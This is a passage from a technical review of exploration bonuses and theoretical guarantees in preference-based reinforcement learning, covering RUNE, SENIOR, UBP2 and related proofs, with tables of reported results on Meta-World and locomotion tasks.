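The bonus of about 0.02 is much smaller than the difference of 0.2 between the means, so the agent still prefers the familiar state, even though one of the three models predicts a much higher reward for the uncertain one. The weight would have to exceed 0.44 to reverse this preference.

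With a weight of 0.05, RUNE's bonus is at most 0.047 per step, because three predictions between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.943. The bonus can therefore change which state the agent prefers when predicted rewards are nearly equal, but it has little effect when they differ by more. It also competes with the reward for policy entropy in Soft Actor-Critic. The entropy coefficient starts at 0.1 in these experiments, so the bonus in the example has the same effect on the objective as a change of 0.23 in the policy's entropy.

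### How long the bonus lasts

Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates and reported the best result for each method. The weight halves every $\ln 2/(-\ln(1-\rho))$, or roughly $0.693/\rho$, steps.

| Decay rate $\rho$ | Half-life in steps | Weight after 10,000 steps | After 100,000 | After 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 0.018 | 0.000002 | 0 |
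| 0.00001 | 69,314 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

If an agent first reaches part of the task at step 500,000, and the models disagree about it as much as in the example above, the bonus is 0.00015 per step on the slowest schedule and practically zero on the other two. The agent then has almost no incentive to stay there long enough for the teacher to see it. In the 50-million-step Atari runs of Ibarz and colleagues, even the slowest schedule would have shrunk the bonus to almost nothing within the first 1% of training.

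Liang and colleagues chose the decay so that the agent would concentrate on the predicted reward as the predictions became more accurate. Like RE3's schedule, the decay doesn't suit a stalled run, where steps pass without informative comparisons.

An implementation can also make the bonus negligible by accident. The published procedure starts counting steps after the exploration phase. If the count includes the exploration phase's 9,000 steps, the fastest schedule will have reduced the bonus's weight to about 0.01% of its starting value by the time the first comparisons arrive.

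### RUNE's original results

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on robotic manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with state vectors as input to both networks and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate over five runs, with and without the bonus. The button-press experiments used an on-policy method, and all the others used *PEBBLE*.

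| Task | Comparisons | Fewer, without | Fewer, with RUNE | More, without | More, with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door close | 500 or 1,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window close | 500 or 1,000 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door open | 2,000 or 4,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 or 5,000 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
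| Drawer open | 5,000 or 10,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep into hole | 5,000 or 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Button press | 10,000 or 20,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |

RUNE did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other two, where both methods always succeeded. The individual differences are weak evidence, though. On closing a door with 500 preference comparisons, the result of 0.80 ± 0.40 is what five runs give when four always succeed and one always fails, so the whole gain may come from one bad run. If each run had an 80% chance of succeeding, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

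Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that don't depend on the teacher's feedback: state entropy, prediction error (ICM) and disagreement between five models of the environment's dynamics. All of them made PEBBLE learn faster, and RUNE's learning curves were the best on every task. This supports the idea that the reward model's uncertainty is a better guide for exploration than general novelty. However, all four bonuses started with the same weight of 0.05 despite having different scales. RUNE's bonus can't exceed 0.047 per step, while a prediction error has no upper limit. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect how well each bonus suited that weight.

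RUNE was also less sensitive than PEBBLE to the number of comparisons. On the window-closing task, cutting each round from 50 comparisons to 10 greatly reduced PEBBLE's final success rate but not RUNE's. RUNE learned to open a door about equally fast with ensembles of three, five or seven reward models. On that task, its reward model was also closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's by the EPIC distance. The researchers computed this distance on states from a random policy, so it may be a poor measure of how accurately the model scores states where the door is nearly open.

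### Results in later tests

Metcalf and colleagues retested RUNE with ten runs per setting, giving both networks state vectors as input and using a perfect scripted teacher. The scores use the same scale as the earlier REED table, where 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | *PEBBLE* | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
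| Two-legged walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Four-legged walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Four-legged walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Cheetah run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Sweep into hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The averages are equal only because of RUNE's very large gain on the four-legged walk with 500 comparisons. Without that row, *PEBBLE* averages 0.44 and RUNE 0.39. When Metcalf and colleagues also included teachers that made mistakes or called close pairs equal, *PEBBLE* averaged 0.53 and RUNE 0.46.

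Metcalf and colleagues were proposing REED as a rival method, so they had less reason to tune RUNE. They kept its published settings, which Liang and colleagues had chosen for manipulation tasks, not for walking or running. The two groups also used different measures. Liang and colleagues reported the final success rate, while Metcalf and colleagues averaged the return over the whole of training. An agent that explores early in training lowers its average return, even if its final success rate is higher. On the sweeping task with 10,000 comparisons, for example, Liang and colleagues reported a rise in final success from 0.80 to 1.00, while Metcalf and colleagues found almost no change in the average return.

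Ni and colleagues, who were also testing a rival method, found a small benefit from RUNE. Over six Meta-World tasks with 250 to 1,000 comparisons each, its final success rate averaged 60%, against 53% for PEBBLE. It did much better at opening a window (60% against 20%) but much worse at locking a door (54% against 82%). These networks also received state vectors.

Together, the three sets of results suggest that the bonus helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with a small average gain at best. No published study appears to have tested RUNE with images as input. Metcalf and colleagues ran image experiments, but only with PEBBLE and their own method.

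### When every comparison so far is a tie

For a stalled agent, the important case is an ensemble trained only on ties. The experiments above don't cover this case because the scripted teachers could rank almost any two clips, so the argument here is based only on the formulas.

After the teacher has judged many pairs of clips from the first platform in Montezuma's Revenge to be equal, each of RUNE's reward models predicts nearly the same reward for every image there. The models' disagreement about an unseen room comes from their random starting weights, so it measures how much an image differs from the labelled clips, and the bonus acts like a novelty bonus. Random network distillation also compares networks that have learned to match only on familiar images. The main difference is that an image becomes familiar to RUNE when the teacher compares clips containing it, rather than when the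 agent sees it.

This could push the agent out of the first room, but at RUNE's usual weight the push is very weak. Suppose the three models all predict 0 for the familiar platform, and their predictions for the new room are independent draws from a normal distribution around 0. The mean of the three predictions is then as likely to be negative as positive. With a bonus of weight $\beta$, the probability that the new room has a higher total reward than the platform is

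$$\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}$$

| Weight $\beta$ | Chance that the new room looks better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 85% |

With a weight of 0.05, the accidental sign of the mean affects the reward far more than the bonus does. This holds however widely the predictions are spread, because the mean and the standard deviation grow together. If a run produces mostly ties, a weight of 0.5 or more is a more sensible starting point, and the weight should stay there until the teacher starts preferring some clips to others. But if the untrained networks output values of around 0.001, even a heavily weighted bonus adds almost nothing compared with the reward for policy entropy, so the total reward would also have to be rescaled.

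The arbitrary offset of a learned reward causes another problem. Ties constrain only the differences between clips, so each model can learn a different constant offset. Three models that predict −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for every image of the platform fit the ties perfectly, but the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.245. If they predict −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the new room, the standard deviation there is only 0.082, and the bonus rewards the agent for staying on the platform. The tanh function limits the size of these offsets but doesn't remove them. Subtracting each model's average prediction over the labelled clips before computing the standard deviation would solve this.

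When the agent learns from pixels, the bonus could lead it to new rooms, which change most of the screen, but fail to reward a small change such as a missing key, which the reward models' encoders may not capture. A television showing static would keep attracting the agent until the teacher had compared enough clips of it, so the distraction would use up labels as well as training time.

Once the teacher has preferred some clips, the bonus depends on more than novelty. If the preferred clips show the gripper near a drawer handle, some of the models may predict high reward when the gripper is near the handle, and others when it is high up. Their predictions agree where the gripper is low and far from the handle, but differ where it is high and far away. Visiting the places where they differ gives the teacher clips that separate the two explanations. A plain novelty bonus would not favor those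 places over equally unfamiliar ones where the predictions agree.

### Paying for places that the teacher has liked

The *SENIOR* method of Ni and colleagues, whose rule for choosing clips with visible movement appeared earlier, also has its own exploration bonus. It pays for positions that are common in the clips the teacher prefers but rare in the agent's recent experience. For a gripper position $p$, the method computes the ratio

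$$g(p)=\frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)}$$

where $\hat f_{\mathcal P}$ is the density of positions in the preference data and $\hat f_{\mathcal E}$ is the density in a sample of the agent's experience. It then rescales the ratios so that the lowest in the sample becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and multiplies them by a weight that starts at 0.1. For example:

| Gripper position | Preference density | Visit density | Ratio | Rescaled | Bonus |
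|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lock | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Above the table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| At rest | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent stores a sample of 1,000 recent steps with these bonuses and refreshes it every 500 or 1,000 steps. About 30% of the steps in each training batch come from this sample. The rest come from the main replay buffer and have only the predicted reward.

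Because of the rescaling, the best position in the sample always has a value of 1, even after the agent has visited it many times. The bonus therefore disappears only because its weight decays, which happens even faster than in RUNE. If the weight decays per environment step, the slowest of the three tested schedules brings it below 1% of its starting value within 50,000 steps. The bonus would then matter mostly through the clips it contributes to the early comparisons.

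With *PEBBLE* as the base method, *SENIOR* reached 86% success on the six tasks and RUNE reached 60%. Ni and colleagues also tried both methods with Meta-Reward-Net, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the comparisons. In that setup, *SENIOR* reached 97% and RUNE 70%, while Meta-Reward-Net alone reached 54%. None of these agents received pixels as input. The exploration bonus helped most with pressing a handle.

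In plots of the robot's movements while it learned to lock a door, the gripper had concentrated on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps with *SENIOR*, but showed no clear concentration there with RUNE. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to RUNE's bonus, which sends the agent wherever the reward is uncertain, including places that have nothing to do with the task.

They then transferred the policies from simulation to a real robot arm and tested the best one from each method 20 times on each of four tasks. Depending on the task, *SENIOR* with Meta-Reward-Net succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts, and RUNE with *PEBBLE* succeeded in 30% to 65%. A depth camera and printed markers supplied the objects' positions, so the policies still didn't learn from raw images.

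This kind of bonus can't get learning started when every comparison is a tie, because there are no preferred clips to define the places worth visiting. It is better suited to an agent that occasionally gets close to the goal. Position alone can also be misleading, since a gripper can hover beside a lock without turning it, much as the Atari agent in Montezuma's Revenge lingered in places its teachers had encouraged.

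Like *SENIOR*'s selection rule, the bonus could work on a real robot arm whose networks see only images. A video game has no gripper, so the densities would have to be computed from a learned encoding of the image. Ni and colleagues didn't test this.

### Planning towards uncertain outcomes

RUNE and *SENIOR* reward an uncertain or promising state after the agent has reached it. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, instead use a learned world model to look for such states in advance. The agent imagines many short sequences of actions, scores each one, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. The score of a plan of $H$ steps is

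$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu_r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu_q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the mean predicted reward of a step and $\mu_q$ is the estimated value of everything after the plan ends. The three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's dynamics and that final value, and each is computed from an ensemble. The reward term uses a measure designed to separate ignorance from noise, while the other two use ordinary disagreement among ensemble members.

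At each step the planner samples 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, keeps the 64 best, and samples new sequences around them. It repeats this six times. The agent can therefore head for an uncertain state several steps away that it has never visited, if the world model can predict the path there. RUNE's agent has to reach such a state by chance before it can be rewarded for visiting it.

The method adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically by comparing the uncertainty of the actions that the current policy would choose with the uncertainty of those that a slowly updated average of earlier policies would choose. A weight rises when the current policy's choices have become less uncertain and falls when they have become more uncertain. This could help with late discoveries, since the weights don't follow a fixed schedule. Once the teacher has used up the budget of comparisons, however, the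 agent stops using the bonus to plan for uncertainty and follows its learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested *UBP2* on ten Meta-World tasks with state vectors, a scripted teacher and 500 to 10,000 comparisons per task. They ran 10 or 15 seeds and averaged the success rate over a million steps of training, leaving out the extreme runs. *UBP2* averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net. The differences were largest on hard tasks, such as opening a drawer (77.7% against RUNE's 35.9%) and hammering a nail (29.9% against 4.6%). RUNE did slightly better at pressing a coffee machine's button.

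Much of the advantage comes from parts other than reward uncertainty, as a test of reduced versions shows. These versions had five seeds each.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing comparisons | 69.3% |
| Without any of the four | 62.6% |

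Removing the bonus for reward uncertainty lowered the overall score by only 0.6 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. It raised the score for opening a door from 70.7% to 84.5% but lowered the score for opening a drawer from 77.7% to 68.3%. Uncertainty about the dynamics, which does not depend on the teacher, mattered much more. This goes against Liang and colleagues' finding that reward disagreement works better than dynamics disagreement.

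Removing $\sigma_r$ doesn't remove all the reward uncertainty. The value estimates learn from the predicted rewards of separate reward models, so $\sigma_q$ still contains some of those models' disagreement. The contrast is therefore weaker than it looks. But these results don't show that reward uncertainty alone would be enough. The average was 67.7% with only reward uncertainty and the rule for choosing comparisons, compared with 70.8% when dynamics uncertainty replaced reward uncertainty and 72.5% when value uncertainty did.

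An unusual rule chooses the comparisons. It adds the mean and the standard deviation of the predicted preferences for the first clip, and the teacher compares the pairs with the highest totals. If three models predict 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, the total is 1.07. Predictions of 0.98 from all three give 0.98, and predictions of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 give 0.66. The rule therefore favours pairs for which most models predict a clear win for the first clip, and can rank a pair with a nearly certain outcome above one whose outcome is uncertain. It may work because the teacher keeps seeing the agent's best behaviour.

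An appendix to *UBP2* contains what seems to be the only published test of a reward-uncertainty bonus with image observations. The agents received images through DINOv2, an encoder already trained on a large collection of pictures. The encoder supplied fixed features, so the training was not end to end from pixels. There were two locomotion tasks with five seeds each:

- On the two-legged walk, *UBP2* did about as well as the same planner without the uncertainty terms and the selection rule. Both beat the methods without a world model.
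- On the cheetah, *UBP2* beat the simpler planner, but a method without a world model beat both.

Nabail and colleagues take this as a sign that optimism helps the planner handle the extra uncertainty of images. The evidence is weak because only one of the two tasks shows a benefit, and the test doesn't separate the effect of reward uncertainty from that of the other changes. In neither task would a scripted teacher normally rate all early clips as equally bad. It is unknown whether the method would get an agent out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

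### Exploring where the reward model is wrong

If reward models disagree about a state even after allowing for differences in offset and scale, most of them must be wrong about it. A bonus for disagreement therefore sends the agent to states where the predicted reward is least reliable, and the agent may learn to exploit the errors. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings often penalise uncertainty instead, because they can't collect new data to correct a mistake.

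The usual reply is that visiting uncertain states produces new comparisons, which will correct the reward model. Experiments by Ibarz and colleagues give this some support, because agents kept exploiting errors in the reward model only when the reward model was frozen. Their agents had no uncertainty bonus, but both the agent network and the reward model learned from pixels.

The reply also explains why a bonus is needed at all, which is to correct underestimates. Overestimates tend to get corrected without one. Suppose the familiar state is worth 0.2, the true reward of an unfamiliar state is −0.2, and three models predict 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 for the unfamiliar state. Their mean is 0.5, so the agent goes there even without RUNE's bonus, which adds only 0.015, and the teacher can mark the behaviour down. Now suppose the unfamiliar state's true reward is 0.5, and the models predict −0.6, 0.1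 and 0.5, as in the first example. Their mean is 0, so the agent stays in the familiar state, and the error persists because the teacher never sees the better one. A large enough bonus would send the agent there, but RUNE's adds only 0.023.

New comparisons correct the errors only if they include clips of the misjudged states. If the agent has spent the last 5 of 200 episodes exploiting an overrated state, and the system draws clips at random from all 200, a round of 10 comparisons has a 40% chance of including at least one clip from those 5 episodes, and a round of 50 has a 92% chance. Choosing pairs by disagreement between the reward models, as RUNE does, should raise these chances, because the bonus and the selection rule favour the same states. Choosing by disagreement doesn't help when the models share an error, because they then agree.

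After the last round of comparisons, RUNE's standard deviations stay fixed, so any weight left on the bonus keeps rewarding the agent for uncertainty that no further comparisons will resolve. The bonus should therefore reach zero some rounds before the end, so that the teacher can judge the behaviour that the predicted reward produces alone. *UBP2* switches off its bonus only when the comparison budget has run out, so no comparisons are left to check how the agent behaves without it.

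Turning the bonus into a penalty after training is not an easy way to make the agent safer. Nabail and colleagues tried this on four tasks by making the planner avoid uncertain outcomes during evaluation. Success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on opening a drawer and from 36.4% to 6.4% on sweeping an object into a hole, but only from 89.5% to 85.9% on opening a faucet. They suspect the uncertainty is useful for guiding exploration but a poor measure of risk. Part of the drop may instead come from using the planner, since the normal evaluation used the learned policy.

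## What can be proved about exploring with comparisons

RUNE and related bonuses have a mixed record in experiments, but theorists have proved that some similar exploration methods succeed under certain conditions. The proofs cover much simpler problems than controlling a robot from camera images. They still show what keeps an agent from stalling, and much of that is missing when the agent learns from pixels.

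### What a guarantee says

Learning in most of these theorems proceeds in rounds. The agent runs two policies once each, a teacher compares the two trajectories (whole episodes, not short clips), and the agent updates its estimate of the reward. The theorem then limits one of three quantities, except with a small probability $\delta$:

- The regret, which is the return the agent gives up while it learns.
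- The number of comparisons it needs before it can output a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return.
- The number of trajectories or environment steps it needs for the same result.

Write $V^*$ for the best possible expected return, and $V(\pi_t)$ and $V(\pi'_t)$ for the expected returns of the two policies in round $t$. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^*-\frac{V(\pi_t)+V(\pi'_t)}{2}\right)$$

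An agent that never leaves the first platform of Montezuma's Revenge loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Most of the bounds below grow only with $\sqrt T$, which rules out getting stuck like this forever. For example, if the regret is at most $10\sqrt T$, the average loss per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.1 after 10,000.

Two other symbols, $d$ and $\kappa$, appear in nearly every bound. Theorists usually assume that a known function $\phi$ summarises each trajectory $\tau$ as $d$ numbers, called features, and that the true return is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ with unknown weights $w$. $\kappa$ measures how uninformative a comparison can be when one trajectory is much better than the other. It is the largest value of $2+e^{x}+e^{-x}$ over all differences $x$ in return. If returns differ by at most 5, $\kappa$ is about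 150, and if they differ by up to 10, it is about 22,000. The notation $\tilde O(\cdot)$ leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how a bound grows but not how large it is.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent gives each policy the benefit of the doubt, judging it by the most favourable reward that still fits the teacher's answers. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, apply this idea to comparisons as follows:

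1. Fit the weights $w$ to the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Discard any policy that another policy beats even under the most favourable plausible weights.
3. From the remaining policies, choose the two whose expected features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons have not tested.
4. Run both policies, ask the teacher which trajectory is better, and repeat.

To find untested differences, the algorithm keeps a matrix $V_t$. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each round adds $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two policies' expected features. The score of a new pair with difference $x$ is

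$$\lVert x\rVert_{V_t^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}V_t^{-1}x}$$

Suppose the two features are time near a ladder and time in the next room. After 99 comparisons of pairs that differ by 1 in only the first feature, $V_t$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair of the same kind scores 0.1, while a pair that differs by 1 in only the second feature scores 1. The agent therefore compares a policy that visits the next room with one that doesn't.

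The optimistic agent doesn't stall when the teacher sees no difference between clips, because even random answers reduce its uncertainty. In the proofs, the teacher always picks a winner, choosing at random when two trajectories are equally good. After 99 random answers, the estimated weight on time near the ladder is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.2. The agent has learned that the ladder alone is worth little, and the next room is now the largest remaining source of uncertainty, so it heads there.

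When the agent knows the environment's dynamics, its regret is $\tilde O(\kappa d\sqrt T)$. When it has to learn them, the bound becomes

$$\tilde O\left(\kappa d\sqrt T+H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|dT}+H^{3/2}|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|dT}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. (The paper's abstract gives a different expression for the extra terms, which also grow with the number of states.)

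Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, remove the dependence on the number of states and the need for a weighted sum. Their algorithm keeps every preference function that fits the answers well enough. Its bonus for a pair of trajectories is the largest difference between any two of those functions' predictions, plus a similar term for the dynamics. With regret measured by how often the best policy would beat the agent's, the bound over $K$ episodes is

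$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{d_{\mathbb P}HK\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}}+\sqrt{d_{\mathbb T}K\log\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb P$ marks quantities for the dynamics and $\mathbb T$ those for the preferences. $\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different functions under consideration. The Eluder dimension, $d_{\mathbb P}$ or $d_{\mathbb T}$, is the length of the longest series of questions in which none of the answers can be predicted with certainty from the earlier ones. For a weighted sum of $d$ features, it is about $d$.

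Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the linear case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors and a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the worst case. But they say that their algorithm is computationally inefficient, so the result shows that there is enough information to learn from, but not that an algorithm can use it efficiently.

### Sampling a reward at random

The difficulty with optimism is finding the pair of policies with the highest score. The score depends on the average features of an entire policy, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't maximise it by adding up a reward at each step. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is a convex maximisation problem, a type that is NP-hard in general. They avoid it by drawing a plausible reward at random:

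1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta_t$ to the answers so far.
2. Draw new weights from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_t$ and covariance $\beta_t^2V_t^{-1}$, where $\beta_t$ sets the amount of exploration.
3. Train a policy on the drawn reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Ask the teacher to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

In the ladder example, the weight on time in the next room varies ten times as much between draws as the weight on the ladder. Some draws give the next room a high reward, and the agent trained on one of them tries to go there. The regret is

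$$O\left(\sqrt{\kappa d^3T\log^3(dT/\delta)}\right)$$

The guarantee for random sampling is weaker than the one for optimism by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. A variant draws the weights around zero instead of $\hat\theta_t$. It may behave badly throughout training, but its final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best after $\tilde O(\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. The variant therefore suits a simulator, where only the final policy matters, better than a real robot.

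Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use posterior sampling when some comparisons already exist. Their method, PSPL, works as follows:

1. Compute a probability distribution over rewards and dynamics from the old comparisons, giving more weight to a careful and knowledgeable teacher.
2. Draw two complete guesses from this distribution and compute the best policy for each.
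3. Run both policies, ask for a comparison, and update the distribution.
4. After $K$ rounds, output the best policy for the most probable reward and dynamics.

The shortfall of the final policy is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3}{K}}\right)$$

where $\delta_2$ limits the chance that the old comparisons alone lead to a bad policy. It shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons if the teacher is good. A $\delta_2$ of 0.01 instead of 1 cuts the number of rounds needed for the same bound by a factor of 100. Old comparisons help much less if they rarely visit the states that matter, which is exactly the problem with data from a stalled agent.

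A practical version of PSPL approximates the random draws by fitting the reward to random subsets of the comparisons, keeping each new one with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6. It had lower regret than two earlier methods on RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small, standard exploration tests without images. These tests favour PSPL because one of the earlier methods, by Pacchiano and colleagues, received none of the old comparisons. Another test used human preferences between computer-generated pictures, but the pictures were the output, not what an agent saw while acting.

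Fitting rewards to random subsets closely resembles training an ensemble of reward models, so a deep-learning system could follow one member at a time instead of rewarding disagreement among them. This would add little exploration if the models became alike, as they did in Driss and colleagues' control experiment.

### Choosing a batch of questions

Asking the teacher one question per round is inconvenient, and many of the questions reveal little. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore change their method in two ways. First, the agent collects many pairs of trajectories, without asking about them, until the determinant of $V_t$, the matrix that tracks tested differences, has grown by a fixed factor. Second, the system chooses which pairs to show the teacher using D-optimal design, a statistical technique for planning experiments. The system repeatedly picks the pair that raises the determinant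 of $V_t$ the most.

In the ladder example, the determinant is $100\times1=100$. Another ladder comparison raises it to 101, while a comparison involving the next room raises it to 200. The choice of comparisons depends only on the trajectories' features, so the system can select a whole batch before receiving any answers. It stops early once the chosen comparisons provide as much information, by this measure, as asking about every pair once.

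The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. If there are 10 features, trajectory features are scaled to a length of at most 1, and a new batch starts each time the determinant doubles, the bound is about 67 batches for 1,000 rounds and 100 for 10,000. The bound doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons in total. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a result that, in the worst case, an agent needs a number of comparisons proportional to $T$ to keep its regret near $\sqrt T$.

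The experiments were small. A simulated cart had to balance a pole, a scripted teacher computed the answers from the true reward, and each method was run ten times for 30 rounds. The task normally supplies positions and speeds, and the paper mentions no image input to either the policy or the reward model. All versions performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The version with D-optimal design performed best and used significantly fewer comparisons than the basic method, which used at most 150.

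The method reduced the number of comparisons but not the number of environment steps. Each round included 30 updates of PPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm. If every update used 4,096 simulated carts for 24 steps, as the paper's figures for the true-reward agent suggest, a run took roughly 88 million steps. The simulation took under three minutes, but a single real cart making 60 steps per second would need about 17 days. Pole balancing also provides useful comparisons from the start, because even a cart moving at random drops the pole sooner on some attempts than on others.

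### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from labelling completely. Their algorithm, REGIME, has five steps:

1. Explore without any reward until a learned model of the dynamics is accurate for every policy under consideration.
2. Use the model to choose $N$ pairs of policies, each time picking the pair whose expected features differ most in directions that the earlier pairs leave untested.
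3. Run each pair once in the real environment.
4. Ask the teacher to compare all $N$ pairs.
5. Fit the reward and compute the best policy for it.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in an environment with a finite number of states, the algorithm needs

$$N_{\text{trajectories}}=\tilde O\left(\frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad N_{\text{comparisons}}=\tilde O\left(\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

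leaving out the dependence on episode length. By Zhan and colleagues' calculation, the method of Pacchiano and colleagues needs the larger number for both, because it asks a question about every pair of trajectories it collects. The table compares the bounds for 4 actions, 10 features and $\kappa=10$, without the common factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

| States | Trajectory pairs, both methods | Comparisons, Pacchiano and colleagues | Comparisons, Zhan and colleagues |
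|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 410,000 | 410,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 million | 40 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 10,000 |

The agent needs fewer comparisons because it can learn how the environment works without a teacher. It needs the teacher only to find the $d$ weights of the reward, however large the environment is. The same trajectories can also be used for several tasks if all their rewards depend on the same features. The comparison counts are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the older method would need 41 times as many comparisons in an environment with 100 states.

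The agent needs fewer comparisons but may need more environment steps, because it has to learn the dynamics even in parts of the environment that the teacher's first few answers would have ruled out. A version whose bound doesn't depend on the number of states needs a number of exploratory trajectories that grows with $d^5$ and, in the full formula, with the ninth power of the episode length. Such a bound is not useful for planning how much data to collect.

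*PEBBLE* follows the same plan more loosely. It explores for 10,000 steps before the first comparison, but it maximises the variety of states instead of differences in the reward's features, and the agent keeps collecting behaviour after the labels arrive. The theorem therefore supports exploring before collecting comparisons, but not *PEBBLE*'s particular exploration bonus.

Zhan and colleagues also reduce $\kappa$ by having the teacher compare single actions, judging each by how well things would turn out if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. If returns differ by up to 10 but no single action changes the outcome by more than 1, $\kappa$ falls from about 22,000 to about 5. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest learned score and never adds the scores up as rewards. The distinction between scores and rewards may matter for the reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge, which arose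 because the system treated judgments of the agent's prospects as rewards.

Demonstrations can narrow the search before the agent receives any labels. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to build a set of policies that contains the expert's policy with high probability, and explores only within that set. This works if the expert's policy is the best available. In Enduro, where the agent outscored the expert, this restriction could exclude policies better than the expert's.

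### Which assumptions fail with pixels

The guarantees depend on conditions that small examples are designed to meet. The table shows what happens to each condition when the policy and the reward model learn their features from images.

| Assumption | What it provides | With features learned from images |
|---|---|---|
| Known features | A record of which differences the teacher has judged | Fails, because the features change during training and may omit the key |
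| A linear or limited set of possible rewards | A limit on how many answers can be surprising | Gives no useful limit for a network that can memorise its clips |
| A planner that solves any reward | A way to reach uncertain places | Fails if the agent can't find a rare reward |
| Accurate dynamics, in the methods that learn a model | Reliable predictions of where a policy leads | Hard to meet, because errors build up over long image sequences |
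| A correct model of the teacher | Answers that average out to the true preference | Doubtful with any input, since people make systematic errors |

The assumption of known features matters most. In the ladder example, random answers led the agent to the next room because it had a separate parameter for that room and a record that no comparison had tested it. An image network trained only on ties has no such parameter. It may encode the two rooms alike, in which case the score for visiting the next room is zero.

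Recognising situations also makes exploration much easier. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. A random policy succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that recognises each situation and remembers which choices failed needs at most 11 attempts, because every failure reveals one correct choice. An agent that sees images must first learn that two slightly different frames can show the same situation.

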